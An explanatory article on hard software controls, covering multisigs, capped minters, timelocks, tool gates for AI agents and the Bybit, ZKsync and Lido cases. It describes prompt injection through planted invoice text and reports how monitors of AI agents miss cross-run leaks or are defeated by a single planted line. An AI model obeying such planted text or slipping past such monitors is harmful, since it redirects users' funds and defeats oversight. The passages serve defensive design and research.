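# Newer hard controls in software: timelocks, scoped permissions, tool gates and verified access rules

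## What makes a control in code hard?

A hard control is a rule that a software system enforces by itself, so that even a fully hostile user, key holder or AI program cannot take the forbidden action. A soft control, such as a company policy or a written instruction to an AI system, works only if the actor complies. Shared computers already had some hard controls in the early 1970s, when hardware kept one person's program out of another's memory. The need for such controls has grown since then. Blockchains, which are ledgers that many independent computers jointly keep and check, put large sums under the control of programs, and organisations now let AI agents spend money, run code and alter records faster than a person can review each step.

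Two standard examples come from blockchains. A multisig is an account that acts only when at least m of its n designated keys have signed. A capped minter is a program that can create new tokens (units of a digital asset) only up to a fixed total and within a fixed period. Thieves have still taken large sums without breaking a signature threshold or a cap. Newer mechanisms, such as forced delays, narrow permissions and checkpoints on AI agents' actions, address risks that those two rules don't cover.

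### The adversary test

In *Software as a substrate of control*, Rafael Fernández (2026) calls a control hard if a fully adversarial actor could not reach the action it restricts, and soft otherwise. Fernández directs the ZKsync Association, which issues the ZK token, and leads research at the Protocol Institute, which studies rules and coordination. In *Constitutional software*, a Protocol Institute report on AI agents, the actor is an agent that actively wants to do the dangerous thing.

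Suppose a company lets an AI agent mint (create) tokens and wants it to mint no more than 1,000,000. The company can write "do not mint more than 1,000,000" into the agent's prompt, and the agent will usually comply. But the minting function would also accept a request for 5,000,000, so one misreading by the agent, or one attacker who persuades it, is enough to break the limit. Alternatively, the company can route all minting through a program that keeps a running total and rejects any request that would push the total past 1,000,000, whatever arguments the agent gives.

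The program with the running total can enforce a limit only if all minting goes through it. If the agent also holds a key that can mint directly, it can bypass the program. Fernández's fuller definition allows for this by calling a control hard when breaking the rule is physically or computationally impossible "within the access boundary", meaning for an actor with a given set of powers. People outside the boundary may have other options. For example, ZKsync's governance cannot raise the cap of a capped minter already in use, but it can authorise another one. A claim that a control is hard is therefore incomplete unless it names the action, the actor and the actor's access.

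Fernández also remarks that hardness depends only on the energy or innovation needed to break it, which seems to conflict with "impossible". Josh Stark makes a similar point in *Atoms, Institutions, Blockchains*, where he calls a system hard to the extent that it can make a chosen statement about the future almost certain to hold. He finds this quality in physical matter, institutions and, more recently, blockchains, and measures it by the probability that the promise holds or the cost of making it false. The two views are compatible because the test gives a yes or no for a particular actor, while the assumptions underneath it can each be broken at some cost. One such assumption is the strength of the cryptography, which better computers may weaken.

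The idea that technology itself makes rules is older than blockchains. Reidenberg (1998), in *Lex Informatica*, argued that system design choices impose rules on a network's users, alongside the rules that governments make. Lessig (2000), in *Lawrence Lessig on the increasing regulation of cyberspace*, brought the idea to a wider public by describing code as the regulator of the internet. Grimmelmann (2005) names Reidenberg's article as the most important precursor of Lessig's version. A rule that nobody can break may still be a bad one, and Lessig worried about who chooses the rules. An online age check could confirm only that a visitor is an adult, or it could also disclose the visitor's name and address, and the people who write the code decide which.

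### Contracts, keys and agents

A smart contract is a program that is stored on a blockchain, holds assets and runs exactly as written. *Introduction to smart contracts*, a guide for users of the Ethereum blockchain, describes it as code and data that sit at an address and that no user controls. Users call its functions by sending transactions, and the network's computers run the code and agree on the result. If a condition in the code fails, the transaction reverts, which means the network discards all the transaction's changes.

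An admin key is a cryptographic key whose holder can change a system's settings, permissions or code. If the key allows its holder to replace a contract's code, the contract runs as written only until the holder changes it. The security firm OpenZeppelin (2025) audited the ZK token in March 2024, before its launch, and found that the first admin could give anyone the right to create or destroy tokens and could also replace the token's code. OpenZeppelin wrote that the system's security ultimately relied on that admin's honesty, at least until a governance contract took over the role.

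An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that pursues a task over many steps. The model itself only produces text. To act, it issues a tool call, which is a request to run an outside function such as sending a payment or deleting a file. Ordinary software receives the request and carries it out, and a hard control can be built into that software. A prompt instruction, by contrast, is part of the model's input, along with every e-mail and web page the agent reads. In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this mixture by planting text in that material, such as a line in an invoice that directs payments to a new account, to make the agent follow the attacker's instructions. The Protocol Institute regards prompts and alignment (work on a model's own aims and conduct) as necessary, but treats them as advisory because they degrade under such attacks.

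### The reference monitor

The requirements for a checkpoint that can withstand a hostile insider are more than fifty years old. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) addressed the US Air Force's desire to let people with different security clearances share one computer. Existing defences kept outsiders away from the machine, but Anderson's panel assumed a malicious user who had a legitimate account and could run arbitrary programs. This user is nearly the same as Fernández's adversarial actor.

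The panel built its answer on the reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the user may do. The list is like a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each file or device, where each cell holds the permitted operations, such as reading or writing. Anderson set three requirements. The mechanism must be tamper-proof, since a user who can alter it can also disable it. The system must run it on every attempt, and any program exempt from the check becomes part of the security apparatus and has to meet the same standard. The mechanism must also be small enough to analyze and test completely, because otherwise nobody can know that it works in all cases.

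The HIS 635 computer with the GCOS III operating system, a commercial system of the day, illustrated the failure. The hardware soundly confined each program to its own stretch of memory. But programs needed the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with that check suspended. Treating the operating system itself as the monitor did not help, because with its supporting software it ran to 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify. Teams that tried to break into systems of the period had succeeded in every known case. Anderson saw limited value even in these attempts, because a team's failure to break in would not have shown whether the system was secure.

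An instruction in a prompt does badly on all of these requirements. Planted text can override it, nothing forces a check against it before each tool call, and a large language model is far too complex to analyze completely. A short smart contract does much better if no admin key can replace its code. Anderson's panel also listed the concept's assumptions: reliable identification of users, physical protection of the equipment, and protected communication between the users and the system. Half a century later, the exchange Bybit lost more than a billion dollars because the communication between its users and the system was not adequately protected.

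### The multisig

In Safe, a widely used multisig wallet on Ethereum, a contract stores a list of n owners and a threshold m, and executes a transaction only if it comes with m valid owner signatures. Fernández compares this to a safe-deposit box that opens only when the customer and the bank turn their keys together.

If a wallet has three keys and requires two to authorise a payment, a thief with one key cannot spend from it, and the owners can still use it after losing one. If a thief has a 1% chance of obtaining each key in a given year, and the three chances are independent, the chance of obtaining at least two is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%, compared with 1% for an account with a single key. An AI agent can hold one of the keys without being able to move funds alone. The Protocol Institute describes a possible treasury in which an agent proposes payments, an automated co-signer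 with fixed limits supplies the second signature, and a human holds the third key for larger amounts.

The arithmetic holds only if the signers' approvals are independent, and Bybit's signers all relied on the same web page. On 21 February 2025 the exchange lost more than $1.4 billion in assets, including 401,347 ether (Ethereum's currency), from a Safe wallet that required three signatures. The FBI (2025) put the total at about $1.5 billion and held North Korea responsible. According to Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, the attackers had compromised a Safe developer's computer and altered the code of the page on which customers prepare and sign transactions, so they did not need to steal a signing key. The page worked normally for everyone else. When a Bybit signer was about to approve a transaction from this wallet, the altered code replaced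 it with another, collected the signature, and then restored the original details so the next signer would also see a routine transfer.

The substitute transaction exploited the wallet's design. The contract that holds the money runs code from a second contract, which contains the wallet's rules. It keeps the address of that second contract in its first storage slot. Safe also permits a delegatecall, an operation in which a wallet runs outside code on its own storage. The attackers had prepared a contract with a function named "transfer" that looked like an ordinary token transfer but wrote a new address into the first storage slot. The wallet checked the three signatures, which were valid, and ran the function. The attackers' code then controlled the wallet, and they emptied it.

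Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) blames the hack on a tampered interface combined with blind signing. *Smart contracts*, another guide for Ethereum users, explains blind signing as approving a transaction without understanding what it will do. The clearest warning to the signers was that the operation type field had changed from 0 to 1, but it appeared among data that people cannot easily read. Even a careful signer might have approved the transaction, because Bybit had made a similar, legitimate delegatecall in January.

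The threshold was hard by the adversary test, and nobody got a transaction through with fewer than three signatures. But the rule limited who could approve transactions, not which transactions they could approve, so signers could approve replacing the rule itself. Rivas and colleagues argue that a simpler wallet, restricted to transfers and without delegatecall, could have shown signers a readable request and possibly prevented the theft. They also suggest an internal service that compares transactions with preset policies. This service would be a hard control only if the wallet required its signature for every transaction, since anyone can submit a Safe transaction that already has enough signatures, as the attackers did here.

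### The capped minter

Capped minters come from ZKsync, a network built on top of Ethereum, whose ZK token has a maximum supply of 21 billion. ZKsync's token holders grant limited rights to create tokens when a programme needs them, whereas many blockchain projects create a treasury of tokens and trust a committee to guard it. ZK Nation's *Capped Minters 101*, a guide to ZKsync's governance tools, lists the most important settings as a cap, a start time and an expiration time, which nobody can change once the contract is deployed. The contract accepts a request to mint x tokens only if it arrives between the start and expiration times and the number already minted plus x does not exceed the cap.

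The guide's sample contract has a cap of 8,301,475 ZK and a window from 15 January to 15 July 2025. If the minter has already created 8,000,000 tokens, a request for 301,475 more goes through, but a request for 301,476 reverts. A request for a single token on 16 July also reverts.

People still make many decisions within those limits. The minter chooses when to mint, how much, and to which address. The admin appoints and removes minters and can pause or permanently close the contract. The separation between these roles is weaker than it looks, because an admin can appoint itself minter, as a user noted in the forum thread *ZK Capped Minter V2*. The original version had no such separation. OpenZeppelin describes an admin who could mint to any address, at any frequency, up to the cap.

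In April 2025 a thief exploited this kind of discretion in contracts related to the capped minter. ZKsync had used three distributor contracts, each with its own cap, for its airdrop, a free distribution of tokens to users in June 2024. Users could claim tokens until 3 January 2025. After that date, a function called sweepUnclaimed let the contracts' admin mint whatever remained and send it to any address, a power that OpenZeppelin's audit had described. ZKsync had meant to transfer the admin role to its governance contract but never did. The role stayed with the temporary account that had held it since deployment. That account was formally a multisig, but it had one key and a threshold of one, whereas ZKsync's minimum elsewhere was three of five.

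On 13 April someone with that key called the function and minted 111,881,122 ZK, worth about $5 million, according to ZKsync's *Incident Report*. A faulty alarm did not go off. Over the next two days the thief exchanged about 67 million tokens for ether, until Matter Labs, the company that processed the network's transactions, blocked the account. ZKsync's Security Council then offered to let the thief keep 10% as a bounty for returning the other 90%, which the thief did on 23 April. ZKsync could not explain how the thief had obtained the key.

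The caps held, so no tokens were created beyond the fixed totals, and the active capped minters were unaffected. But a cap limits only how much can be lost. Within that limit, the holder of the key chose the recipient and took the entire remainder at once. A stolen key would allow the same thing with any capped minter that had no further restrictions.

### What newer mechanisms add

Both thefts consisted of actions that the rules permitted, so requiring more signatures or lowering the cap would have changed the odds or the size of the loss, but the same kind of theft would still have been possible. The simplest addition is a timelock, which forces a minimum wait between the approval of an action and its execution, so that someone has time to read what the signers have really approved. ZKsync now has such an add-on, which ZK Nation's *Minter Mods Overview* describes as a veto window between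 a request to mint and the minting itself. The wait helps only if someone is watching, and ZKsync's alarm was broken in April 2025.

Scope limits restrict a key to named actions, targets or amounts. If the contract had allowed Bybit's signers to make only plain transfers, their signatures could not have rewritten the wallet, whatever the web page showed them. A rate limit, which caps how much can happen in a given period, would have helped more at ZKsync. With a cap of 1 million tokens a day, the thief could have minted only two or three million before investigators found the source on 15 April.

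Data flow is mainly a concern with AI agents. An agent that is allowed to read customer records and send e-mail can leak those records without any further permission, and signature thresholds and spending caps do not prevent this. Information flow control labels the data and tracks the labels, so that rules can limit where the data goes.

The rule in the code may not be the rule its developers intended. In the airdrop contract, OpenZeppelin found a check that compared each claim with the maximum when it should have compared the total claimed so far. With a maximum of 1,000, two claims of 600 could each have passed. The developers corrected the mistake, but they depended on an auditor to notice it. Formal verification instead provides a machine-checked proof that a program has a stated property in every case the model covers.

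## Which rules can software enforce?

A capped minter works because a program can check whether granting each request would break the cap. Many other rules that people would like to enforce do not give a program such a clear test. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out which rules can be enforced by the most common method, in which a monitor watches a system's steps and halts it just before a step that would break the rule. Reference monitors and firewalls both work this way.

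### Safety properties

A run is the sequence of steps a system takes, and it may go on forever. Schneider's monitor has information only about the steps so far and the step about to happen. It has no information about what the system will do later or would have done with different inputs. An enforceable rule must therefore apply to each run separately and depend only on the steps up to that point. The monitor also cannot allow a forbidden step on the assumption that a later step will correct it, because the system may stop before then.

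Rules that meet these conditions are safety properties. Every violation of a safety property shows after a finite number of steps, and nothing that follows can repair it. Write P(σ) for "run σ obeys the rule", σ[..i] for the first i steps of σ, and σ[..i]τ for those steps followed by a continuation τ. Then P is a safety property if, for every run σ:

not P(σ) ⇒ there is an i such that, for every τ, not P(σ[..i]τ)

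One of Schneider's examples is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. The monitor needs only two states, "no file read yet" and "file read". It starts in the first, where it allows everything. When the system reads a file, the monitor moves to the second, where it allows everything except sending. The run "read, compute, send" breaks the rule at the third step (i = 3), and no later step can undo the violation.

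Capped minters and multisigs have the same form. The bad step is a mint that takes the total past the cap, or a transaction with too few signatures. Smart contracts reject such a request and keep running instead of halting, but Schneider noted that this does not widen the class of enforceable rules. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) proved a similar result for tool gates, which are checkpoints outside an AI agent that allow or block each tool call. A gate that must decide before the call takes effect, and must never interfere with a run that obeys the rule, can enforce only safety properties.

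A software monitor can enforce a rule only if the rule is a safety property. The monitor must also have enough memory to track the rule, protection from the system it monitors, and the power to stop a step that would break the rule.

Schneider's example from online commerce falls outside the class. Suppose a customer pays and the seller must then provide a service. A monitor can stop the seller from doing anything else after the payment, but the seller can still do nothing. "Every payment leads to service" is a liveness property, meaning that any finite run can still continue in a way that satisfies the rule. It is not a safety property, because the service might still come however long the customer has waited.

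### Monitors that hold actions back

*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) also lets the monitor suppress actions that the system attempts and insert actions on the system's behalf. Such a monitor, called an edit automaton, can report an action to the system as done while only storing it, then carry it out later if the whole sequence of actions turns out to be permitted.

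To show the limit of a gate that must decide at once, Ray uses the rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. If the gate allows a payment, the confirmation may never come, but if it blocks the payment, it also blocks the lawful sequence "pay, confirm". An edit automaton holds the payment until the confirmation arrives, then releases both, so an unconfirmed payment never goes out.

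This method covers what Ligatti and colleagues call renewal properties, in which an infinite run obeys the rule exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings do. A run that obeys the rule therefore keeps reaching points where the monitor can release the actions it has stored. Every safety property is a renewal property, and so are some liveness properties. But the rule "close every resource that you open" is not. A system could open resource 1, open 2, close 1, open 3, close 2, and so on forever. It eventually closes every resource, but at least one is always open after the first step, so the monitor can never safely release the stored actions.

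The delay queue in a timelock is a monitor of this kind. It stores each approved action until the wait is over, unless someone with the right to cancel removes it first. *Runtime enforcement of timed properties revisited* (2014) calls such monitors "time retardants" because they correct a sequence of events by adding delays. The rule "nothing executes until two days after approval" is a safety property, so a monitor could also enforce it by rejecting early requests. The advantage of the queue is that others can inspect a request while it waits.

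Staged commit applies the same idea to a whole task. *Cordon* (2026), a system for AI agents, puts changes to local data in a shadow copy and holds actions that affect the outside world in an outbox. It checks the complete flow before releasing any of them. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) also handles actions that cannot wait. If a task fails, it discards whatever it has not yet released and tries to compensate for reversible actions that have already taken effect. It holds irreversible actions until the task commits.

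Some actions lose their purpose when a monitor delays them. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of an e-mail whose reply determines the next step. The monitor must send the e-mail to get the reply, and cannot unsend it if the system then misuses the answer. Actions whose effect depends on the time pose a similar problem. A monitor also cannot insert an action that requires a secret key it does not have.

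### Why secrecy needs a stricter rule

Suppose a program holds a secret bit, 1, and prints 1. It may have copied the secret or tossed a coin. The two runs look identical, so to tell them apart we would need to know what the program could have printed if the secret had been 0.

In *Hyperproperties* (2009), Clarkson and Schneider gave that name to rules about sets of program runs. They describe a program that may print 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. Its possible outputs do not depend on the secret, since it can print either value whatever the secret is. But if we remove every run except those in which it prints the secret bit, the program leaks the secret every time, even though each remaining run was permitted before. A safety property, by contrast, still holds when any of the permitted runs are removed.

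In *Local Allow, Global Deny*, Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to an AI scheduling assistant that may reveal which calendar slots are free, but not why the others are busy. In one run, a busy slot holds an ordinary meeting, and the assistant offers slot 10. In another, the same busy slot holds a confidential interview, and the assistant offers slot 11. Slots 10 and 11 are free in both runs, so neither offer breaks the rule by itself, but the choice between them depends on why the other slot is busy. Pandey and colleagues proved that a monitor that checks one run at a time and never raises a false alarm will detect none of these leaks, because each run is compliant on its own and flagging it would be a false alarm.

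They also asked nine language models to judge the assistant's steps one at a time, in 30 trials each. Eight models never blocked a leaking run. The ninth, Kimi-K2.6, blocked three, but also one of 30 harmless runs. When the same models saw both runs together, eight flagged the leak in all 30 trials, and Llama-4-Maverick flagged it in 17.

One response is to compare runs. *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces* (Chalupa, Henzinger and Oliveira da Costa, 2025) describes a monitor that constructs the runs it needs for comparison, using functions that the rule's author supplies. Pandey and colleagues found no such comparison in the six agent guardrails they surveyed.

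The usual response is to enforce a stricter rule that a monitor can check on a single run. Schneider had already observed that monitors said to prevent information flow actually enforce such a rule. The stricter rule gives protection but also blocks harmless actions. Information flow control, which labels data, can be more selective, but a tracker that follows only copied data would miss the calendar leak, because the offered slot contains no text from the confidential entry. According to Pandey and colleagues, a tracker that also followed indirect influence would reject nearly every disclosure made after the assistant had read the reasons.

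### Four rules

**"Spend at most 100 a day"** is a safety property. As with a capped minter, the monitor must keep a running total, but this total resets each day, so the monitor needs the current date as well as the amount of every payment. Ray's version sets a daily limit for each recipient, which requires a separate counter for each. A daily limit also needs a trusted clock, because anyone who can change the date can reset the total. Even with a correct clock, the rule lets an agent spend 100 just before midnight and another 100 just after. An owner who objects to this has to limit spending over any 24 hours instead, and the monitor must then store the time of each recent payment.

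Under the rule **"repay the loan eventually,"** the monitor can record repayments and track the outstanding debt, but it can never detect a violation, because the borrower might still pay tomorrow. Halting the borrower's account would make repayment less likely. An edit automaton could insert the repayment only if it controlled enough of the borrower's money.

When a debt has a deadline, a violation occurs at a definite moment, and a monitor can detect it with only a clock and a record of the debt. But the monitor can't prevent it. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes actions that a monitor can control from those it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock. If the deadline passes without a payment, the event that breaks the rule is the passage of time, which no program can block. A lender can get around this by attaching the rule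 to something that software does control. If the borrower deposits collateral in a smart contract at the start, "do not release the collateral before repayment" is a safety property that the contract can enforce.

**Do not leak this file.** The exact rule concerns what an outsider could infer across different runs. The simplest substitute is Schneider's "no send after file read". To enforce it, the monitor must see all reads and sends, but it only has to remember whether the file has been read. Once it has, the monitor blocks every message, including those unrelated to the file. Under a finer substitute, the monitor tracks which data came from the file and blocks only messages that contain them. Under either rule, "send" has to cover every route out of the system. Schneider warned that a system might have many ways to send messages, some of them well hidden. For an AI agent, these could include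 a web request or an edit to a shared document. It is often easier to withhold the information. For example, a scheduling assistant that receives only free and busy times cannot base its offers on why someone is busy.

For the rule **"act in the customer's interest"**, nobody can write down what the monitor should see or remember, because whether a sale served a customer depends on the customer's aims, the alternatives and often later events. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that code implementing any written policy should agree with that policy on every decision, but ordinary language is too ambiguous for anyone to check this directly.

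A language model can judge such cases, but it makes mistakes, and a cautious model can keep an agent from completing its tasks. In one of Ray's experiments, a small model screened another agent's tool calls for signs of attack. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 4.7% to 0.4%, but the screening model blocked 78% of calls, and the agent's task success rate fell from 25% to 18%.

### Narrow rules and visible actions

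Rules are easier to enforce when they concern a narrow action that the monitor can observe and stop. Software can enforce "do not cancel a ticket for a flight that has already flown" by checking the flight record inside the cancellation function, but "treat customers fairly" does not specify an action to check. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) examined the requirements in three sets of test tasks for AI agents, covering customer service, a car's voice assistant and medical records. They judged 93 of 126 requirements (74%) to be enforceable in code, and 95% of those needed only simple checks. The other 33 concerned tone, invented information, the order of steps in a conversation, and common sense.

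The 74% probably overstates the share of an ordinary policy that code can enforce. Hong and colleagues chose two of the three sets because the rules in them were already checkable, and used language models to write the rules for the third. In their wider review of 80 benchmarks, 61% had no stated security or safety requirements, and another 24% had only broad goals.

A company can sometimes replace a vague rule with a narrower one that software can enforce. Hong and colleagues give the example of an instruction not to offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. A program cannot reliably tell what counts as asking, but it can block the compensation tool until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". The tool would then stay blocked for a customer who writes "I want my money back". The company has to decide whether certain enforcement is worth the lost flexibility.

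A precise rule also fails if the monitor lacks the facts it needs. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, applied rules such as "no irreversible action without an earlier approval" to recorded runs from AgentDojo, a test suite for prompt injection. The rules flagged 70% of successful attacks but also 29% of harmless runs. The records contained no approvals, so the monitor flagged every action of a risky type. Rules that also checked where a payee's details came from were better at telling attacks from harmless runs, but a single planted line defeated a simple version of this check in 94–99% of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. Tying each detail to the lookup that produced it stopped this attack without adding false alarms.

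## How does a forced delay stop a bad action?

A timelock makes every approved action wait, and people decide during the wait whether to stop it. Because the timelock needs no rule for telling good actions from bad ones, it is simple to build and easy to describe exactly.

### From proposal to execution

Suppose a lending service on a blockchain has a multisig whose signers can replace its code. The developers add a timelock contract with a two-day delay and transfer the right to replace the code from the multisig to the timelock. The signers can now only send requests to the timelock.

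At noon on Monday the signers propose an upgrade. The timelock stores the exact call it will make, including the target contract, the function and the inputs, and the earliest time the call can run, noon on Wednesday. Any attempt to execute it sooner reverts. Until then anyone can read the stored call, and anyone with the power to cancel can delete it. If nobody does, the signers can execute it once the wait ends. They cannot change the inputs during the wait, because a changed call is a new request with its own two-day wait.

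By the adversary test, a timelock stops a hostile signer from executing an action within two days of queuing it, but not after that. A thief who has stolen enough keys can queue a call that empties the service, wait two days and run it, even if the timelock works as designed. The delay doesn't make the theft harder, but it gives the public two days' notice.

The delay helps only if it is longer than the time needed to respond. Someone has to notice the queued action, work out from raw call data what it would do, and then cancel it or withdraw the money.

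Beanstalk, a stablecoin project on Ethereum, lost about $182 million in April 2022 although its rules included a wait. Its emergency procedure let a two-thirds majority execute a proposal one day after submission. An attacker submitted a proposal to hand over the project's funds, waited a day, and then took out a flash loan, which a borrower must repay within the same transaction. The attacker used the loan to acquire a two-thirds majority, pass the proposal and take the money. Nobody had stopped the proposal during the day it was public. The wait also came before the vote, when the proposal had little support and gave people little reason for alarm. A wait between approval and execution would probably have been more useful, though that is an inference.

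### Who can shorten the wait, and who can cancel

If a thief with the admin keys could set the delay to zero directly, they could bypass the timelock with one extra transaction. Changes to the delay must therefore go through the timelock itself. A request to cut the wait from two days to zero then spends two days in the queue, where it is a very clear warning of an attack. The same rule applies to any other power that would let its holder avoid the queue, such as replacing the timelock's code or giving another account a direct right to upgrade the service.

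A separate guardian should also be able to cancel actions, but not propose them, because a thief with the keys of the people who queue actions would not cancel the theft. A thief who steals only the guardian's key can't take any money, but can block every action, including the guardian's own removal. Designers can limit this risk by making the guardian's power expire, or by making the guardian's removal impossible to cancel.

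A guardian may also need to pause the service. Cancelling a queued upgrade doesn't stop an attacker who is already exploiting a flaw, and the repair has to wait in the queue too. A pause can halt the service until the repair is ready to execute.

### Lido's growing delay

Lido lets people stake ether, which means locking it up to help run the Ethereum network in return for rewards. Depositors receive a token called stETH, which they can later redeem for their ether and rewards. But holders of a different token, LDO, vote on changes to Lido's code. They form the Lido DAO, an organisation that governs itself through votes recorded on the blockchain. Lido's *Dual Governance 101* describes how a hostile majority of LDO votes could upgrade the contracts or redirect users' withdrawals.

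An ordinary timelock is a poor fit for Lido because stakers may not be able to withdraw before a hostile upgrade takes effect. Ethereum limits how quickly they can leave, and in busy periods the queue can last weeks or months. A fixed delay long enough for the worst case would also hold up every harmless upgrade. Lido's Dual Governance is instead a timelock that gets longer as more stETH holders object. LDO holders approved it almost unanimously in June 2025, according to The Block's *Lido DAO votes to enable dual governance, giving stakers veto power*.

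A proposal first goes through a public vote, which Lido lengthened in March 2025 to three days of voting and two more for objections. If it passes and falls within Dual Governance's scope, it then waits at least three more days, during which stETH holders can object by locking their tokens in an escrow contract. If less than 1% of all stETH stays locked throughout, the proposal can be scheduled, and it can run one day later. According to Lido's *Dual Governance*, a note on the system's settings, stETH holders can no longer object during that last day, and only an emergency committee can stop the proposal. The minimum wait after the vote is therefore four days.

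Once the locked share passes 1%, the system enters a state called veto signalling, in which nobody can execute any proposal within its scope. sam, pshe and colleagues (2024), in *Dual Governance mechanism design*, give a formula for how long this lasts. With the values that Lido adopted, if R is the locked share in per cent and lies between 1 and 10, the wait in days is:

T(R) = 5 + (R − 1) / (10 − 1) × (45 − 5)

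The wait is 5 days when holders lock 1% and 45 days when they lock 10% or more. Between those levels, each additional percentage point adds about 4.4 days, so locking 5.5% makes the wait 25 days. The contract recalculates the wait whenever the locked share changes.

Suppose a proposal enters Dual Governance on day 0, and on day 2 objectors lock 5.5% and leave it there. Veto signalling lasts until day 27. A three-day deactivation period follows, so other holders can see the veto is ending and add tokens to prolong it. On day 30 a cooldown of at least five hours begins, during which the proposal can be scheduled. The proposal can run on day 31 instead of day 4.

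| State | Can the DAO submit proposals? | Can pending proposals go ahead? | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Yes | Yes, after three days | Until the locked share passes 1% |
| Veto signalling | Yes | No | 5 to 45 days |
| Deactivation | No | No | Up to 3 days |
| Cooldown | No | Yes, if submitted before the veto began | At least 5 hours |
| Rage quit | Yes | No | Until the withdrawals finish, plus 7 days |

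Both sides can back down during veto signalling. LDO holders can vote to cancel the pending proposals, and objectors can take back their tokens after locking them for five hours.

A "veto" by stETH holders can delay a proposal but never cancel it. If they still have more than 10% locked after 45 days, the system enters the rage quit state. The escrow contract sends all the locked tokens for withdrawal, and their owners can no longer take them back or stop the exit. Governance cannot execute anything in scope until seven days after the withdrawals finish. The ether then stays in the escrow, where LDO holders have no power over it, for at least another 60 days. Lido adds 15 days to that wait for each further rage quit in a row, up to 180 days. The contested proposal may eventually go ahead, but it will not be able to affect the objectors' ether.

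Dual Governance does not cover everything Lido's DAO does. In the discussion under the system's formal proposal, *LIP-28 Dual Governance*, a contributor explained that spending from the DAO's treasury never passes through the system, and neither does the routine work of most committees.

Committees can also override the delay. A fault that stops withdrawals during a rage quit can cause a deadlock, because the rage quit cannot end until the withdrawals finish, and the repair cannot execute until the rage quit ends. A tiebreaker committee can then push a pending proposal through if two of its three groups of outsiders agree.

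The emergency committee has broader powers. Four of its seven members can activate an emergency mode, and five can then execute scheduled proposals or disable Dual Governance, which returns control to LDO voters. Users therefore have to trust that five members will not side with a hostile LDO majority. The committee's powers were due to expire in June 2026, but Lido contributors proposed keeping them for another year, partly because AI tools were finding more flaws in code that auditors had already checked. According to *What the vote is about*, a guide to checking the resulting vote, the extension had to go through Dual Governance itself.

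### What the proofs cover

Runtime Verification (2024), a company that checks smart contracts mathematically, proved two properties of a simplified model of Dual Governance before its launch. The first, the maximum lock, limits how long objectors can hold up governance without a rage quit. If veto signalling begins at time s, and the largest share locked before the cooldown is R_max, the cooldown begins no later than:

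s + T(R_max) + 5 hours + 3 days + 2 seconds

For a peak of 5.5%, this is just over 28 days after the veto begins, and for the longest possible veto it is just over 48 days. The proof assumes that someone triggers each change of state as soon as it is due, because a smart contract does nothing until a transaction calls it. The proof does not cover rage quits, whose length depends on how quickly Ethereum processes withdrawals.

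The second property, staker reaction time, protects the objectors. If they lock at least a share R_min within three days of a proposal's submission and never let the total fall below it, nobody can execute the proposal until T(R_min) has passed since its submission, whatever the LDO holders do. With 5.5% locked, the guaranteed delay is 25 days.

A proof about a model does not show that the code matches the model. Runtime Verification's *Dual Governance Formal Verification* (2025) therefore examines the compiled contracts, using a tool that replaces concrete inputs with unknowns and follows every path the program could take. The tests confirmed that attempts to schedule or execute a proposal too early revert, and that a cancelled proposal can never run, even in emergency mode. They also confirmed that only the contract that carries out approved proposals can change the delays, which stops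 a thief from setting the wait to zero. Other tests showed that objectors cannot prolong a veto by repeatedly locking and unlocking the same tokens, because they have to lock more than their previous peak.

These results also rest on simplifications. The company used reduced models of the stETH token and the withdrawal queue, and tested the timelock with proposals that contained a single action. It proved a minimum duration for rage quits but no maximum.

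That gap mattered in July 2025, soon after the launch, when an anonymous researcher reported that anyone could repeatedly call the function that starts the seven-day period at the end of a rage quit. Each call restarted the period. According to Lido's *DG weakness reported through Immunefi*, an attacker could have used this to keep governance frozen and stop departing users from claiming their ether. The flaw did not contradict the proof, because a rage quit that never ends still meets its minimum duration.

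Nobody exploited the flaw, and exploiting it would have required a rage quit first. The fix made the function revert if the period had already started, but it had to go through governance. According to Lido's *Dual Governance Security Upgrade Plan*, voting began on 3 September, and the approved fix then entered the timelock, with execution expected on 12 September. Meanwhile, the emergency committee was ready to activate emergency mode if the locked share reached 1%. A timelock delays fixes as well as attacks, which is one reason to keep an emergency power alongside it.

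### Can objectors abuse the veto?

A veto that anyone with enough tokens can trigger invites griefing, which means obstructing others without direct gain. Someone with slightly more than 1% of stETH could stop all proposals in scope for about eight days, counting veto signalling and deactivation. This costs little, because locked stETH keeps earning rewards. The cooldown prevents a griefer from blocking governance forever, but under these settings they could still limit it to one five-hour window roughly every eight days. Locking more tokens makes each blockade longer, about 28 days with 5.5% of stETH and about 48 days with 10%. A longer blockade takes more than 10% and triggers a rage quit, in which the griefer's own tokens leave Lido and the resulting ether stays locked for at least two months.

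Before the launch, Lido had two outside teams test the settings. 20squares analysed the incentives with game theory, and CollectifDAO simulated the behaviour of stETH holders. Both supported the design overall. 20squares concluded that it worked mostly as intended against plainly malicious proposals, but was less certain about proposals whose consequences were unclear. It also warned that a rush to lock tokens could congest the network when the veto was most needed.

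Both analyses had to assume how quickly people would react. Exchanges, custodians and smart contracts hold much of the stETH, so its owners must withdraw it before they can object. CollectifDAO found that with a rage quit threshold of 12.5% or more, these slower holders would increasingly fail to reach the threshold in time. It also suggested raising the minimum lock from five hours to several days, because an attacker might bribe objectors to withdraw their tokens just before a proposal could go ahead. Lido kept the five-hour minimum, but later changed the contract's limits so that governance could raise it to up to 48 days without deploying a new system.

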